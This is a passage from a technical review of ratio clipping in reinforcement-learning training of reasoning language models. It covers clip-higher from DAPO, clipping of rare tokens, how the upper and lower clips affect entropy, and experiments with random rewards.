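The mean squared ratio under the old policy equals 1 when the policy has not changed. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² adds 1 to this mean, roughly doubling it, while moving only 0.01 of the probability mass. The old policy samples the token on average once in 10,000 draws, and that sample has a weight of 100. Limiting large ratios can therefore be reasonable even when little mass has moved.

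Reducing this noise does not always help. Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time. Without any mask, training eventually collapsed, and it collapsed sooner when they capped the weights at 3. They suspect this happened because the cap mostly weakens the gradients of rare tokens.

They then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. Blocking negative-advantage updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, and these made up no more than 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 blocked too few updates to prevent the collapse.

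This result supports using probability mass to identify dangerous updates, but it doesn't show that the ratio clip fails to block them. A token that loses 0.5 of probability mass has a ratio of at most 0.5, so a lower clip limit of 0.8 would block these updates too. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves only 0.19, and the test doesn't show that falls of that size do harm.

### Which tokens the clip stops

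Measurements during training show that the clip acts mostly on rare tokens. *DAPO* reports that the tokens stopped by the upper clip have probabilities below about 0.2. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with clip-higher, the raised upper limit from *DAPO*, and the clipped tokens still typically had probabilities below 0.15. *CE-GPPO* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) finds that the tokens outside the clip range are mostly rare on both sides. The lower clip allows every token the same fractional fall, so rare tokens probably predominate on that side because their ratios move further.

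Li and colleagues measured what share of all clipping was upper clipping of tokens with probability below 0.2. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with fixed limits, the share was about 20%, though with symmetric limits it reached 60% in the first 50 steps. For most of the run, then, about 80% of clipping was lower clipping or upper clipping of more probable tokens. Clipping could still affect rare tokens, but the overall clip rate is a poor measure of that effect.

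Rare tokens' share of all clipping also depends on how often the model samples them, so it is meaningful only relative to that base rate. *DCPO* (2025) reports that about 95% of the tokens generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probabilities above 0.9 after about 60 training steps, and about 97% after 100. The upper clip can't act on any of these tokens, and the lower clip can act only after a large fall in probability. If other models are similarly confident, tokens with probabilities below 0.2 make up at most a few percent of the text, so their 20% share of all clipping is disproportionately large.

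The number of clipped tokens is still a poor measure of harm. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. It discards about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but trains more efficiently. The algorithm also weights answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Even so, discarding many tokens evidently need not slow training if the remaining gradient is good enough.

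### Are the clipped tokens reasoning steps?

A common argument is that clipping rare tokens matters because some of them open new lines of reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, gives "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" as examples. The base model gave these words low probabilities, and their ratios tended to be high during training. According to the report, the clip removed them after the first update on each batch, so they contributed nothing to later updates on that batch. If such words often lead to a correction, the model would be slower to learn to correct itself.

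Qi and colleagues list the tokens that the clip stopped most often at step 50 of a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base: 50 from answers with positive advantages, where the ratio had passed 1.28, and 50 from answers with negative advantages, where it had fallen below 0.8. The positive list includes "Wait", "Instead", "Next" and "Since", and the negative list includes "However", "Thus" and "Wait". Qi and colleagues conclude that the clip interferes with tokens that are often critical to solving the problem.

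The lists only weakly support that conclusion. "The" comes first in the positive list and second in the negative one, and "1" is near the top of both. By a rough count, only six or seven entries in each list are connectives or words that signal reconsideration. Most of the rest are articles, prepositions, digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols. "Spiral" also appears, presumably because of the wording of one or two problems.

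The ranking uses raw counts, so a common word can come first even if only a small fraction of its occurrences are clipped. For example, if "the" occurs 100 times as often as "Wait" and is clipped twice as often in total, each "Wait" is 50 times as likely to lose its gradient. A word as infrequent as "Wait" may well have a high clip rate, but we can't confirm this from the lists without knowing how often each token occurred.

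Which words are clipped also depends on the upper limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, finds that a limit of 0.2 mostly clips connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but". A looser limit clips fewer tokens, and more of them are "is", "the" and commas. That could explain why "the" leads the positive list of Qi and colleagues, who used 0.28. *Part I* attributes the clipping of these function words to small differences between the sampling and training policies, which would make it largely a response to noise.

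There is also evidence that rare tokens are not always reasoning tokens. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) sorts frequently used words by their average probability. The words with the lowest averages are mostly generic content words, such as "output", "particular" and "location", which a writer could often replace without changing the meaning. Operators, brackets and variable names have the highest averages, and an error in one can ruin a solution.

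A word's rarity depends on the state, and an average for each word hides this. "The" is very likely after some phrases and very unlikely after others, and the clip acts on its probability in one particular state. An unlikely "the" might begin a different argument or only reword the same one. Qi and colleagues also found that clipped tokens often come from high-entropy states, where the model spreads its probability over several continuations. This fits the idea that clipped tokens mark forks in the reasoning, but a choice between synonyms also has high entropy.

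### Removing the clip for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues tested whether the lost gradients matter by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the mathematics problems from *DAPO*, using GRPO with limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above. They removed both limits for every sampled token whose old probability was below a threshold α and kept them for all other tokens. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary algorithm.

Training reward rose clearly faster at α = 0.1 than at α = 0. The baseline already had a raised upper limit, so this gain was in addition to any from clip-higher. The two runs differ only in how they treat rare tokens, so comparing them gives more direct evidence than any count of clipped tokens. The comparison shows that the discarded gradients were useful on balance for one small model on one set of problems. Faster growth in training reward does not by itself mean that the model reaches a better policy.

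The tokens that were still clipped also had higher probabilities as α increased. This would happen under almost any clipping rule, because raising α removes the rarest tokens from the count, although Qi and colleagues take it as confirmation that the clip is biased against rare tokens.

The modified rule limited neither mass nor ratios for tokens below α, so a token with probability 0.09 could have risen to 0.9 within one batch without losing its gradient. The faster learning therefore doesn't show that limiting mass is better than limiting ratios, either. The change also removed the limits on both rises and falls for rare tokens, and a further test that relaxed one limit at a time found that the two directions affect training differently.

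## Raising the upper limit

Qi and colleagues removed both limits only for rare tokens. A milder and far more common change is to keep both limits for every token but raise the upper one. *DAPO* introduced this change in March 2025 as clip-higher, with ε_high at 0.28 and ε_low still at 0.2.

The change is a response to entropy collapse. In the project's first runs with plain PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly, and the answers sampled for some prompts became nearly identical. Such answers usually get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Training also can't reinforce a better answer if the policy no longer samples it.

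*DAPO* attributes the collapse to the upper clip. The clip lets the probabilities of unlikely "exploration" tokens rise only slightly, while the "exploitation" tokens that the model already prefers remain free to rise. A higher limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further.

This argument compares the probability increases that the limit permits, but common tokens rarely change that much because their gradients are small. It also assumes that the blocked increases would be useful. GRPO credits every token of a correct answer equally, so clip-higher allows larger increases for incidental word choices as well as for useful reasoning steps.

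*DAPO* left the lower limit unchanged on the grounds that a larger ε_low would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero and shrink the range of answers that the model samples. A token whose probability falls to the lower limit in every batch loses half of that probability in just over three batches at ε_low = 0.2, and in just over two at 0.28. This loss is hard to reverse, since a token that the model no longer samples can't receive a positive advantage.

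### How much more a token can gain

Clip-higher raises the largest gain in log-probability per batch by about 35%, from ln 1.2 (0.182) to ln 1.28 (0.247). If every batch moves token C of the running example exactly to the limit, C reaches its tilted target in 20 batches instead of 27. Without a KL penalty, it reaches certainty in 28 batches instead of 38. The extra room is tiny in absolute terms, since one batch can now raise C from 0.001 to 0.00128 instead of 0.0012.

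Clip-higher raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which changes the mask only for positive-advantage tokens with ratios between those values. These tokens now keep their gradient. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, clip-higher roughly halved the share of all tokens that lost their gradient. The lower limit was the same in both runs, so either many of the clipped tokens had ratios just above 1.2, or the policy itself changed differently during training.

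The new setting also replaces a slight bias towards falls in probability with a slight bias towards rises. Limits of 0.2 on both sides are symmetric in the ratio but not in the log-probability. If a token's probability rises to the upper limit in one batch and falls to the lower limit in the next, it ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting value, and ten such pairs reduce it by about a third. With clip-higher, each pair multiplies the probability by 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024, and ten pairs increase it by about 27%. The two movements would cancel at an ε_high of 0.25. Real tokens don't alternate this regularly, so these figures only illustrate the bias.

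Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, used a variant with ε_low at 0.22 and ε_high at 0.28. The product of its limits is 0.998, so a rise to the upper limit and a fall to the lower one almost exactly cancel. They justify the setting as *DAPO* does, as a way to explore without unstable updates, and don't mention this balance.

### The original ablation

*DAPO* tested its changes on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with no earlier instruction training. The test set was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for school students. Each row of the table adds one change to the configuration above it.

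| Configuration | AIME 2024, mean@32 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | +3 |
| + average the loss over tokens instead of answers | 42 | +1 |
| + replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, which is a small difference for this test. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, random sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, and repeated training runs would add more variation. Clip-higher has a much clearer effect on entropy, which falls quickly without it and stays much higher with it.

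The order of the rows affects how much credit each change gets. The last change, which *DAPO* calls dynamic sampling, keeps drawing new prompts until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong answers. It works better if the policy still produces varied answers, so part of its 8-point gain may depend on clip-higher. Clip-higher might also have added more or less than 2 points if it had come first, while the training signal still included penalties for truncated answers. Separating these contributions would require further runs, such as one that removes only clip-higher from the finished system.

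### Entropy in later experiments

Other groups have reproduced the effect on entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*. Entropy collapsed when both limits were 0.2 but rose during training when ε_high was raised to 0.28.

They also tested *DAPO*'s decision to leave ε_low unchanged. Raising ε_low to 0.28, with ε_high at 0.2, produced the deepest entropy collapse of all their settings. Lowering it to 0.12 kept entropy above the default run's. Both results support *DAPO*'s choice and fit Park and colleagues' finding that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it.

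Higher entropy does not always come with higher accuracy, however. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming result may reflect transfer between subjects more than any benefit of low entropy.

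*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds no stable relationship either. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *DAPO* had the best accuracy of the 7B models, 77.2%, when each model always chose its most probable next token. GTPO, another method, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0%. *DAPO*'s pass@64 was 92.6%, below the best method's 94.8%, even though its designers intended clip-higher to preserve variety, which might be expected to help on that measure.

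### Accuracy in later experiments

The largest reported benefit is in programming. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems from Codeforces, using GRPO without a KL penalty. With ε_high at 0.2, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor. Raising it to 0.28 caused entropy to rise and improved accuracy dramatically. In preliminary runs, 0.32 was significantly better still, but they kept 0.28 for their other experiments.

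Their intuitive explanation is that the higher limit lets training reward correct answers more strongly than it penalises wrong ones, which helps keep the policy's entropy up. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues find that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of entropy collapse. The effect on entropy also depends on which of these tokens get the extra weight. The upper clip mostly stops rare tokens from gaining probability, and when a rare token does gain probability, the distribution usually becomes more even.

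Li and colleagues compared clip-higher with symmetric GRPO on four models. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which is an easier competition, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the averages over the three tests.

| Model | mean@32, symmetric | mean@32, clip-higher | Change | Change in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
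| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | +2.9 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Three of the four models improved by amounts similar to the 2 points in the original ablation, but the gains were uneven across the tests. For the two smallest models, more than three-quarters of the gain in mean@32 comes from AMC 2023. The 3B model's 8-point rise in pass@32 comes mostly from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 8.8% to 23.9%, or by four or five problems out of 30. On the 7B model, clip-higher raised the AMC 2023 score slightly and lowered the two AIME scores by 0.5 and 1.9 points.

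The 1.5B model's symmetric runs repeatedly collapsed at around step 340 of a planned 800, so its symmetric score presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. If so, the 2.1-point difference understates the benefit of clip-higher to anyone who trains for the full 800 steps without watching for a collapse. It may also overstate the benefit at equal training time.

### Dependence on the starting model

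The clearest negative result is in *Part I*, where raising the upper limit barely changed the entropy of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and reduced their accuracy. With the aligned versions of these models, which had already been through instruction and reasoning training, it slowed the fall in entropy and consistently improved accuracy. Those gains can't have been large, since training as a whole added only about 2% to the aligned models' accuracy in the baseline runs.

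*Part I* suggests that the base models changed too little between updates for the limit to matter. The clip affected only about 0.3% of their tokens. The paper also describes the base models as less capable of exploration, so a higher limit did not lead them to better solutions.

The difference between base and aligned models can't fully explain the results, because *DAPO* and Jin and colleagues both started from base models and clip-higher had a large effect on entropy in both cases. The number of gradient steps per batch, which was 16 in *DAPO*, may matter more. *Part I* used batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers, and its stated global batch size was also 1,024 answers, which is consistent with a single gradient step per batch. If so, only numerical mismatch could trigger clipping, and raising the upper limit would have little effect.

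The best value of ε_high also varied. *Part I* tested values from 0.2 to 0.32 on the aligned models. The 4B model's accuracy rose steadily up to 0.32, so its best value may be higher, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. After preliminary runs on Codeforces, Hübotter and colleagues favoured 0.32 for an 8B model of the same family. A setting that suits one model on mathematics may therefore not suit it on programming, or under a different batch size and learning rate.

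### When entropy keeps rising

A fixed upper limit does not change with entropy, so even if 0.28 is high enough to stop entropy from collapsing, the clip does not prevent it from rising too far afterwards. *DAPO* found that a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, but it associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) shows how a strong asymmetry can destabilize training. Its method replaces the ratio limits with separate budgets for rises and falls in probability. With equal budgets, Qwen3-8B-Base's reward rose steadily and its entropy settled at a moderate level. With a much larger budget for rises, entropy exploded and reward suddenly dropped. The paper attributes this to probabilities becoming much easier to raise than to lower. These budgets don't translate directly into values of ε_high, so the experiment doesn't identify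 a dangerous setting for clip-higher. At ε_high = 0.28, the largest rise in log-probability exceeds the largest fall by only about 11%.

Li and colleagues also cite work by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which clip-higher delayed entropy collapse, but performance often collapsed after levelling off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, gives a possible reason. Clip-higher loosens a limit on rare tokens, but training still concentrates probability by repeatedly reinforcing tokens that are already likely.

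That account favors Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that restricts updates on tokens that have both high probability and high advantage. In the runs it describes, Clip-Cov brought entropy to a steady level that clip-higher had not reached. But although Clip-Cov acts on the cause of the entropy collapse, it does not guarantee stability either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and did not recover. By then most of its answers were wrong and reached the length limit, so most updates carried no learning signal from the rewards, and Clip-Cov rarely had a token to restrict.

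### Settings in published training runs

Developers of larger models have adopted clip-higher too. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes removing the KL penalty and raising the upper limit so that rare but useful reasoning steps can become more probable. Mistral adjusted ε_high between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable, and describes careful tuning as crucial.

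A fixed limit doesn't respond to changes in entropy, so Mistral in effect adjusted it by hand. The adjustment was small, since raising the limit from 0.26 to 0.28 increases the largest gain in log-probability per batch by about 7%. Mistral's decision to make it suggests that entropy responded visibly to small changes, but the learning rate, the data and the policy's progress also affect entropy, and a single run isn't enough to isolate the limit's effect.

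*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, likewise sets the upper limit slightly above the lower one and credits the idea to *DAPO*. It also multiplies the loss by a separate, capped ratio that corrects for differences between the sampling and training programs. The PPO ratio then uses only probabilities from the training program, so numerical mismatch between the programs doesn't push it toward either clipping limit.

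These choices show that training at scale can succeed with clip-higher. They are weak evidence that clip-higher caused the success, because each developer changed several parts of GRPO at once. Similar values from different developers are also not independent evidence that 0.28 is best, since most projects copy it from *DAPO*, as *Part I* notes.

The same ε_high can also have different effects in different systems. Mistral's sampling programs run continuously and receive new weights while generating an answer, so parts of an answer may come from policies several updates old. This means ratios can start further from 1 than in a system that waits for each batch to finish, so an ε_high of 0.28 can block a different share of the updates.

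### One constant for every token

Li and colleagues object that no single ε_high suits both rare and common tokens. This objection still applies with clip-higher, because the allowed increase in a token's probability is still proportional to its old probability.

The table shows how the allowed gain grows with ε_high. The gain is largest, at ε_high/(1 + ε_high), for a token with probability 1/(1 + ε_high). Above that probability, the upper clip never acts.

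| ε_high | Largest gain from 0.001 | Largest gain from 0.1 | No upper limit above | Largest gain from any probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.28 | 0.00028 | 0.028 | 0.781 | 0.219 |
| 0.32 | 0.00032 | 0.032 | 0.758 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

A token with probability 0.001 can gain a full percentage point in one batch only if ε_high is at least 10. At that setting, a token with probability 0.1 could reach probability 1 in one batch. A token with probability 0.8 has no effective upper limit once ε_high reaches 0.25, so the usual clip-higher setting already removes its limit.

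Clip-higher raises the upper clipping parameter from 0.2 to 0.28, which gives every token 35% more room to increase in log-probability. Probability mass is a better measure of whether the batch is still a reliable guide, and by that measure most of the extra room goes to common tokens, where it isn't needed. A token at probability 0.001 can gain another 0.00008, while a token at 0.5 can gain another 0.04, which is 500 times as much.

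Common tokens may rarely use the extra room, but one result suggests that giving it to them still lowers performance. Li and colleagues designed limits that are wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. When they loosened the limit on common tokens to the clip-higher level, average mean@32 fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models.

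## How the two limits change entropy

Clip-higher usually keeps entropy higher, and widening the lower limit makes entropy collapse faster. Park and colleagues explain both effects with one calculation. When one token holds most of the probability, as it does at most states in a language model, the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the rewards measure, so they could test it with random rewards.

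### The entropy change, term by term

A token's surprise is −log π(a|s), and entropy is the average surprise of the tokens a policy samples. Entropy rises when probability moves to tokens with above-average surprise and falls when it moves to those below average. Let H be the entropy at state s. A token's excess surprise is u(a) = −log π(a|s) − H, which is positive when the token's probability is below exp(−H).

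Of the simplified updates that Park and colleagues analyse, the easiest to read is the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its masked advantage times a step size η, then rescales. For a small step, entropy at state s changes by about

η d { E[A u] + p E[max(−A, 0) u | X] − q E[max(A, 0) u | Y] }.

The expectations are over tokens sampled from the current policy. d is the average number of times an answer from the old policy visits the state. X is the set of tokens with ratios below 1 − ε_low, and p is their total probability under the current policy. Y and q are the corresponding set and probability for ratios above 1 + ε_high.

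- E[A u] is the effect of the update without a clip. It is negative when positive advantages fall mostly on tokens that the policy already favours.
- The term with p is the lower clip's contribution. Tokens in X have already lost more than ε_low of their old probability, and the mask cancels any further downward push on them. If they are unlikely tokens, so that u is positive, this keeps entropy higher.
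- The term with q is the upper clip's contribution. The mask cancels further upward pushes on tokens that have already risen past the limit. If they are unlikely, this keeps entropy lower.

The running example, with an entropy of 0.331, shows how much each token can contribute.

| Token | Probability | Surprise | Excess surprise u | Probability × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.105 | −0.225 | −0.203 |
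| B | 0.099 | 2.313 | 1.982 | 0.196 |
| C | 0.001 | 6.908 | 6.577 | 0.007 |

Suppose the upper clip cancels an upward push with an advantage of 1. For one visit to the state, this leaves entropy 0.196η lower than the push would have if the token is B, but only 0.007η lower if it is C. The effect on entropy therefore comes mainly from moderately unlikely tokens. If C's probability fell to zero and A's rose by the same amount, entropy would fall only from 0.331 to 0.323, so a stable entropy curve is weak evidence that the policy can still produce the rarest tokens.

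With ordinary gradient steps, each token's contribution is multiplied by roughly one more factor of its probability, so rare tokens count for even less. Park and colleagues show that the two clips still have opposite effects on entropy.

### Why one token has to dominate

Whether each limit raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it stops. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and 60 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.13, so the dividing line exp(−H) is about 0.044. If the likely token rises past 0.48 and the upper clip blocks a further increase, the clip raises entropy by keeping the distribution from concentrating further.

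This can't happen when one token holds nearly all the probability, because that token can't reach the upper limit. The other tokens reach both limits easily. Suppose an update lowers token A from 0.90 to 0.88, and the other tokens share the gain in proportion to their probabilities, as they do under the natural gradient. Their probabilities all rise by a factor of 1.2, the usual upper limit, while A's ratio is still 0.98. If A instead rises to 0.92, the others all fall to 0.8 times their old probability, the usual lower limit. In both cases, the clip acts only on the other tokens, which have above-average surprise.

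Park and colleagues call this the heavy-head condition and measured how often it held while they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of states before training and at 92% by step 360. On five benchmarks, the figures were similar for larger models that had not had this training, at 85% to 92% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 66% to 82% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

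However, their proof requires a top probability higher than 0.9, at least about 0.987 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small step size. The share of states above 0.99 was 63% before training and 86% at step 360, so the theorem leaves out a substantial minority of states. The threshold is this high because the proof covers the worst case, in which the remaining probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. In the running example, A has a probability of only 0.90, but the signs still hold because B and C are both far below the dividing line of 0.718. The proof also considers only clipping that follows a single update from one sample of the top token, whereas real batches contain many samples.

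For a uniform policy, every token has the same surprise, so u is always zero and both clip terms vanish. Park and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B random weights, which makes its distribution nearly uniform, and training it on random rewards for 30 epochs. They narrowed the clip range to 0.02 on each side because clipping almost never happened at 0.2. Entropy varied by no more than 0.00006 within each run, whether both limits were active or only one. This agrees with the theory but is only weak evidence for it, since entropy would also stay constant if the policy hardly moved.

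### Random rewards isolate the clip

With true rewards, the unclipped term E[A u] can hide the clip's contribution. Park and colleagues remove it by letting a coin flip decide each answer's reward. The advantage is then independent of the token, and the average excess surprise is zero by definition, so E[A u] is zero too. What remains is half the average size of the advantages, multiplied by

p E[u | X] − q E[u | Y].

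Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained this way on GSM8K, and results were averaged over three runs per setting. As predicted, tightening the lower limit raised entropy and tightening the upper limit lowered it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell.

When the two limits are equal, the upper clip may have the larger effect for two reasons. A rise in the probability ratio from 1 to 1.2 is a smaller change in log-probability than a fall from 1 to 0.8, so tokens can reach the upper limit sooner. The formula also weights tokens by their current probability, so if two tokens had the same old probability, one at a ratio of 1.2 counts 50% more than one at 0.8.

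Entropy also fell under equal limits in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the random rewards came from biased coins or a normal distribution. The opposite effects of the two clips were still clear with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, although a penalty this weak does little to keep the policy near the reference model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) use a different calculation to reach the same conclusion about ordinary clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards several times, with both limits at 0.2 in some runs and no clipping in others. Entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs. It rose in the unclipped runs, although Park and colleagues' formula predicts no change.

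The difference comes from terms proportional to η², which that formula leaves out. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, entropy is 0.325. A random update that doubles the odds of the likely token lowers entropy to 0.206, and an equally large update in the other direction raises it to 0.474. The average is 0.340, so updates that cancel on average still raise entropy. Chen and colleagues show that, with two tokens, random updates raise entropy on average when the likelier token has a probability above about 0.824 and lower it when the probability is below that.

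Entropy can change under random rewards even without a clip, so comparing a clipped run with an unclipped one is a better test of the clip than checking whether entropy rises or falls in a single run. Using that comparison, both groups find that clipping with equal limits lowers entropy. Only Park and colleagues test the two limits separately in experiments.

### Does clipping explain gains from random rewards?

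Random rewards attracted attention because they sometimes improve accuracy. According to Chen and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that coin-flip rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500, but not several other model families. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the upper clip. This limit allows a larger absolute increase in probability for a likely token than for an unlikely one, so training would strengthen what the model already tends to do. Accuracy would rise if the model's usual approach is better than its occasional alternatives.

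Park and colleagues' result supports the first half of this argument, since the upper clip favours likely tokens at most states. Chen and colleagues' runs count against the second half. MATH500 accuracy often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it. Without the clip, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random-reward training, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with the clip. The gains therefore don't require clipping, though clipping can keep a run from breaking down.

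Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to dismiss the clip. In their Qwen runs, only about 0.1% of tokens were clipped, and they calculate that the unclipped surrogate was at least 17 times as large as the upper clip's correction to it. This argument is less convincing than the runs. Under random rewards, the surrogate's updates vary randomly in direction and largely cancel over many batches, while the upper clip blocks only increases in a token's probability. A much smaller effect can accumulate if it always has the same sign, and the steady fall in entropy in their clipped runs suggests that it did.

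Their alternative explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. If 12 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, true rewards of 0 and 1 would give those 12 a total centred reward of 3. Coin flips reduce this total by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. With eight correct answers, the total is 4, and coin flips reduce it by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The stronger model's smaller and less variable loss may explain why its accuracy fluctuates less. But coin flips reduce the total to zero on average in both cases, so the calculation gives no reason to expect accuracy to rise.

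*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. The experiments trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for a checkpoint from the end of pre-training, and by 26.8 points for one from slightly later, after the developers had begun a second stage of training on a more selective mix of data. Four of the eight runs from the later checkpoint produced most of that gain, ending at 59.0% to 77.5% accuracy. Large gains were not typical of the twelve checkpoints from this second stage, for which the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

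To separate the effect of the model from that of the answers it trains on, Mao and colleagues trained the same two checkpoints on identical stored answers and random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The gap between the checkpoints can't come from the number of correct answers that happened to get a reward, because that number was the same for both.

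The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Clipping alone can't explain this difference, because the algorithm was the same in both cases, but the experiments didn't vary the clip and so don't rule out an effect from clipping. Mao and colleagues also note that *Spurious Rewards* itself reports occasional high-scoring runs without clipping.

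### The two clips under true rewards

Random rewards provide no useful learning signal, and the theory uses separate logits instead of a shared network, so Park and colleagues ran a matched test on Qwen2.5-3B with true rewards and the standard AdamW optimiser. They took one gradient step on a batch, then made four copies of the model and its optimiser state. The copies took the same second step with no clip, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, or both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, covering nearly 400,000 tokens, and measured entropy at the same states each time.

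| Change in entropy, in thousandths | Other clip off | Other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the lower clip | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Switching on the upper clip | −1.57 | −1.48 |

The upper clip changes entropy two to three times as much as the lower clip does, and switching on both lowers entropy by about 0.00094 in a single step. A training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. These figures are averages without error ranges, but the signs of the effects match the theory, even though the parameters are shared. The signs also match the full training runs, in which removing the upper clip raised entropy and removing the lower clip reduced it.

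True rewards also lower entropy. With no upper clip and ε_low at 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under true ones, though it stayed higher than with both clips. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to training suppressing incorrect reasoning paths. In the decomposition, the unclipped term is negative under true rewards and outweighs the lower clip's contribution. Clipping is therefore only one cause of entropy collapse, and removing the upper clip may not prevent it.

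To test whether the extra entropy helps accuracy, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the problems from *DAPO* three times per setting. The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023, with standard deviations across the three runs.

| Setting | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
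| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper clip raised pass@32 by 5 points and left mean@32 almost unchanged. The model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts but was no more accurate on a typical attempt. The pass@32 ranges with and without the upper clip overlap only between 55.9 and 56.2. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. With three runs per setting, this is suggestive but not conclusive. Removing the lower clip gave the lowest averages on both measures, but its ranges also overlap the baseline's, and the overlap is much wider for pass@32.

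The results vary considerably between tests. Without the upper clip, pass@32 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, a gain of between three and four problems out of 30, and the ranges don't overlap. On MATH500 it fell from 88.3% to 85.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. A spread that large across three runs means at least one did much worse than the others. Removing the lower clip produced a similar standard deviation on MATH500, 14.4 points. Both limits may therefore help keep training stable as well as affect entropy.

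### Changing only the lower limit

Most work on asymmetric clipping varies ε_high, but the lower limit, ε_low, can also control entropy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of ε_low between 0.1 and 0.3 and ε_high between 0.2 and 0.3. Pass@32 was higher in the settings with higher entropy, while mean@32 had no clear relationship with entropy.

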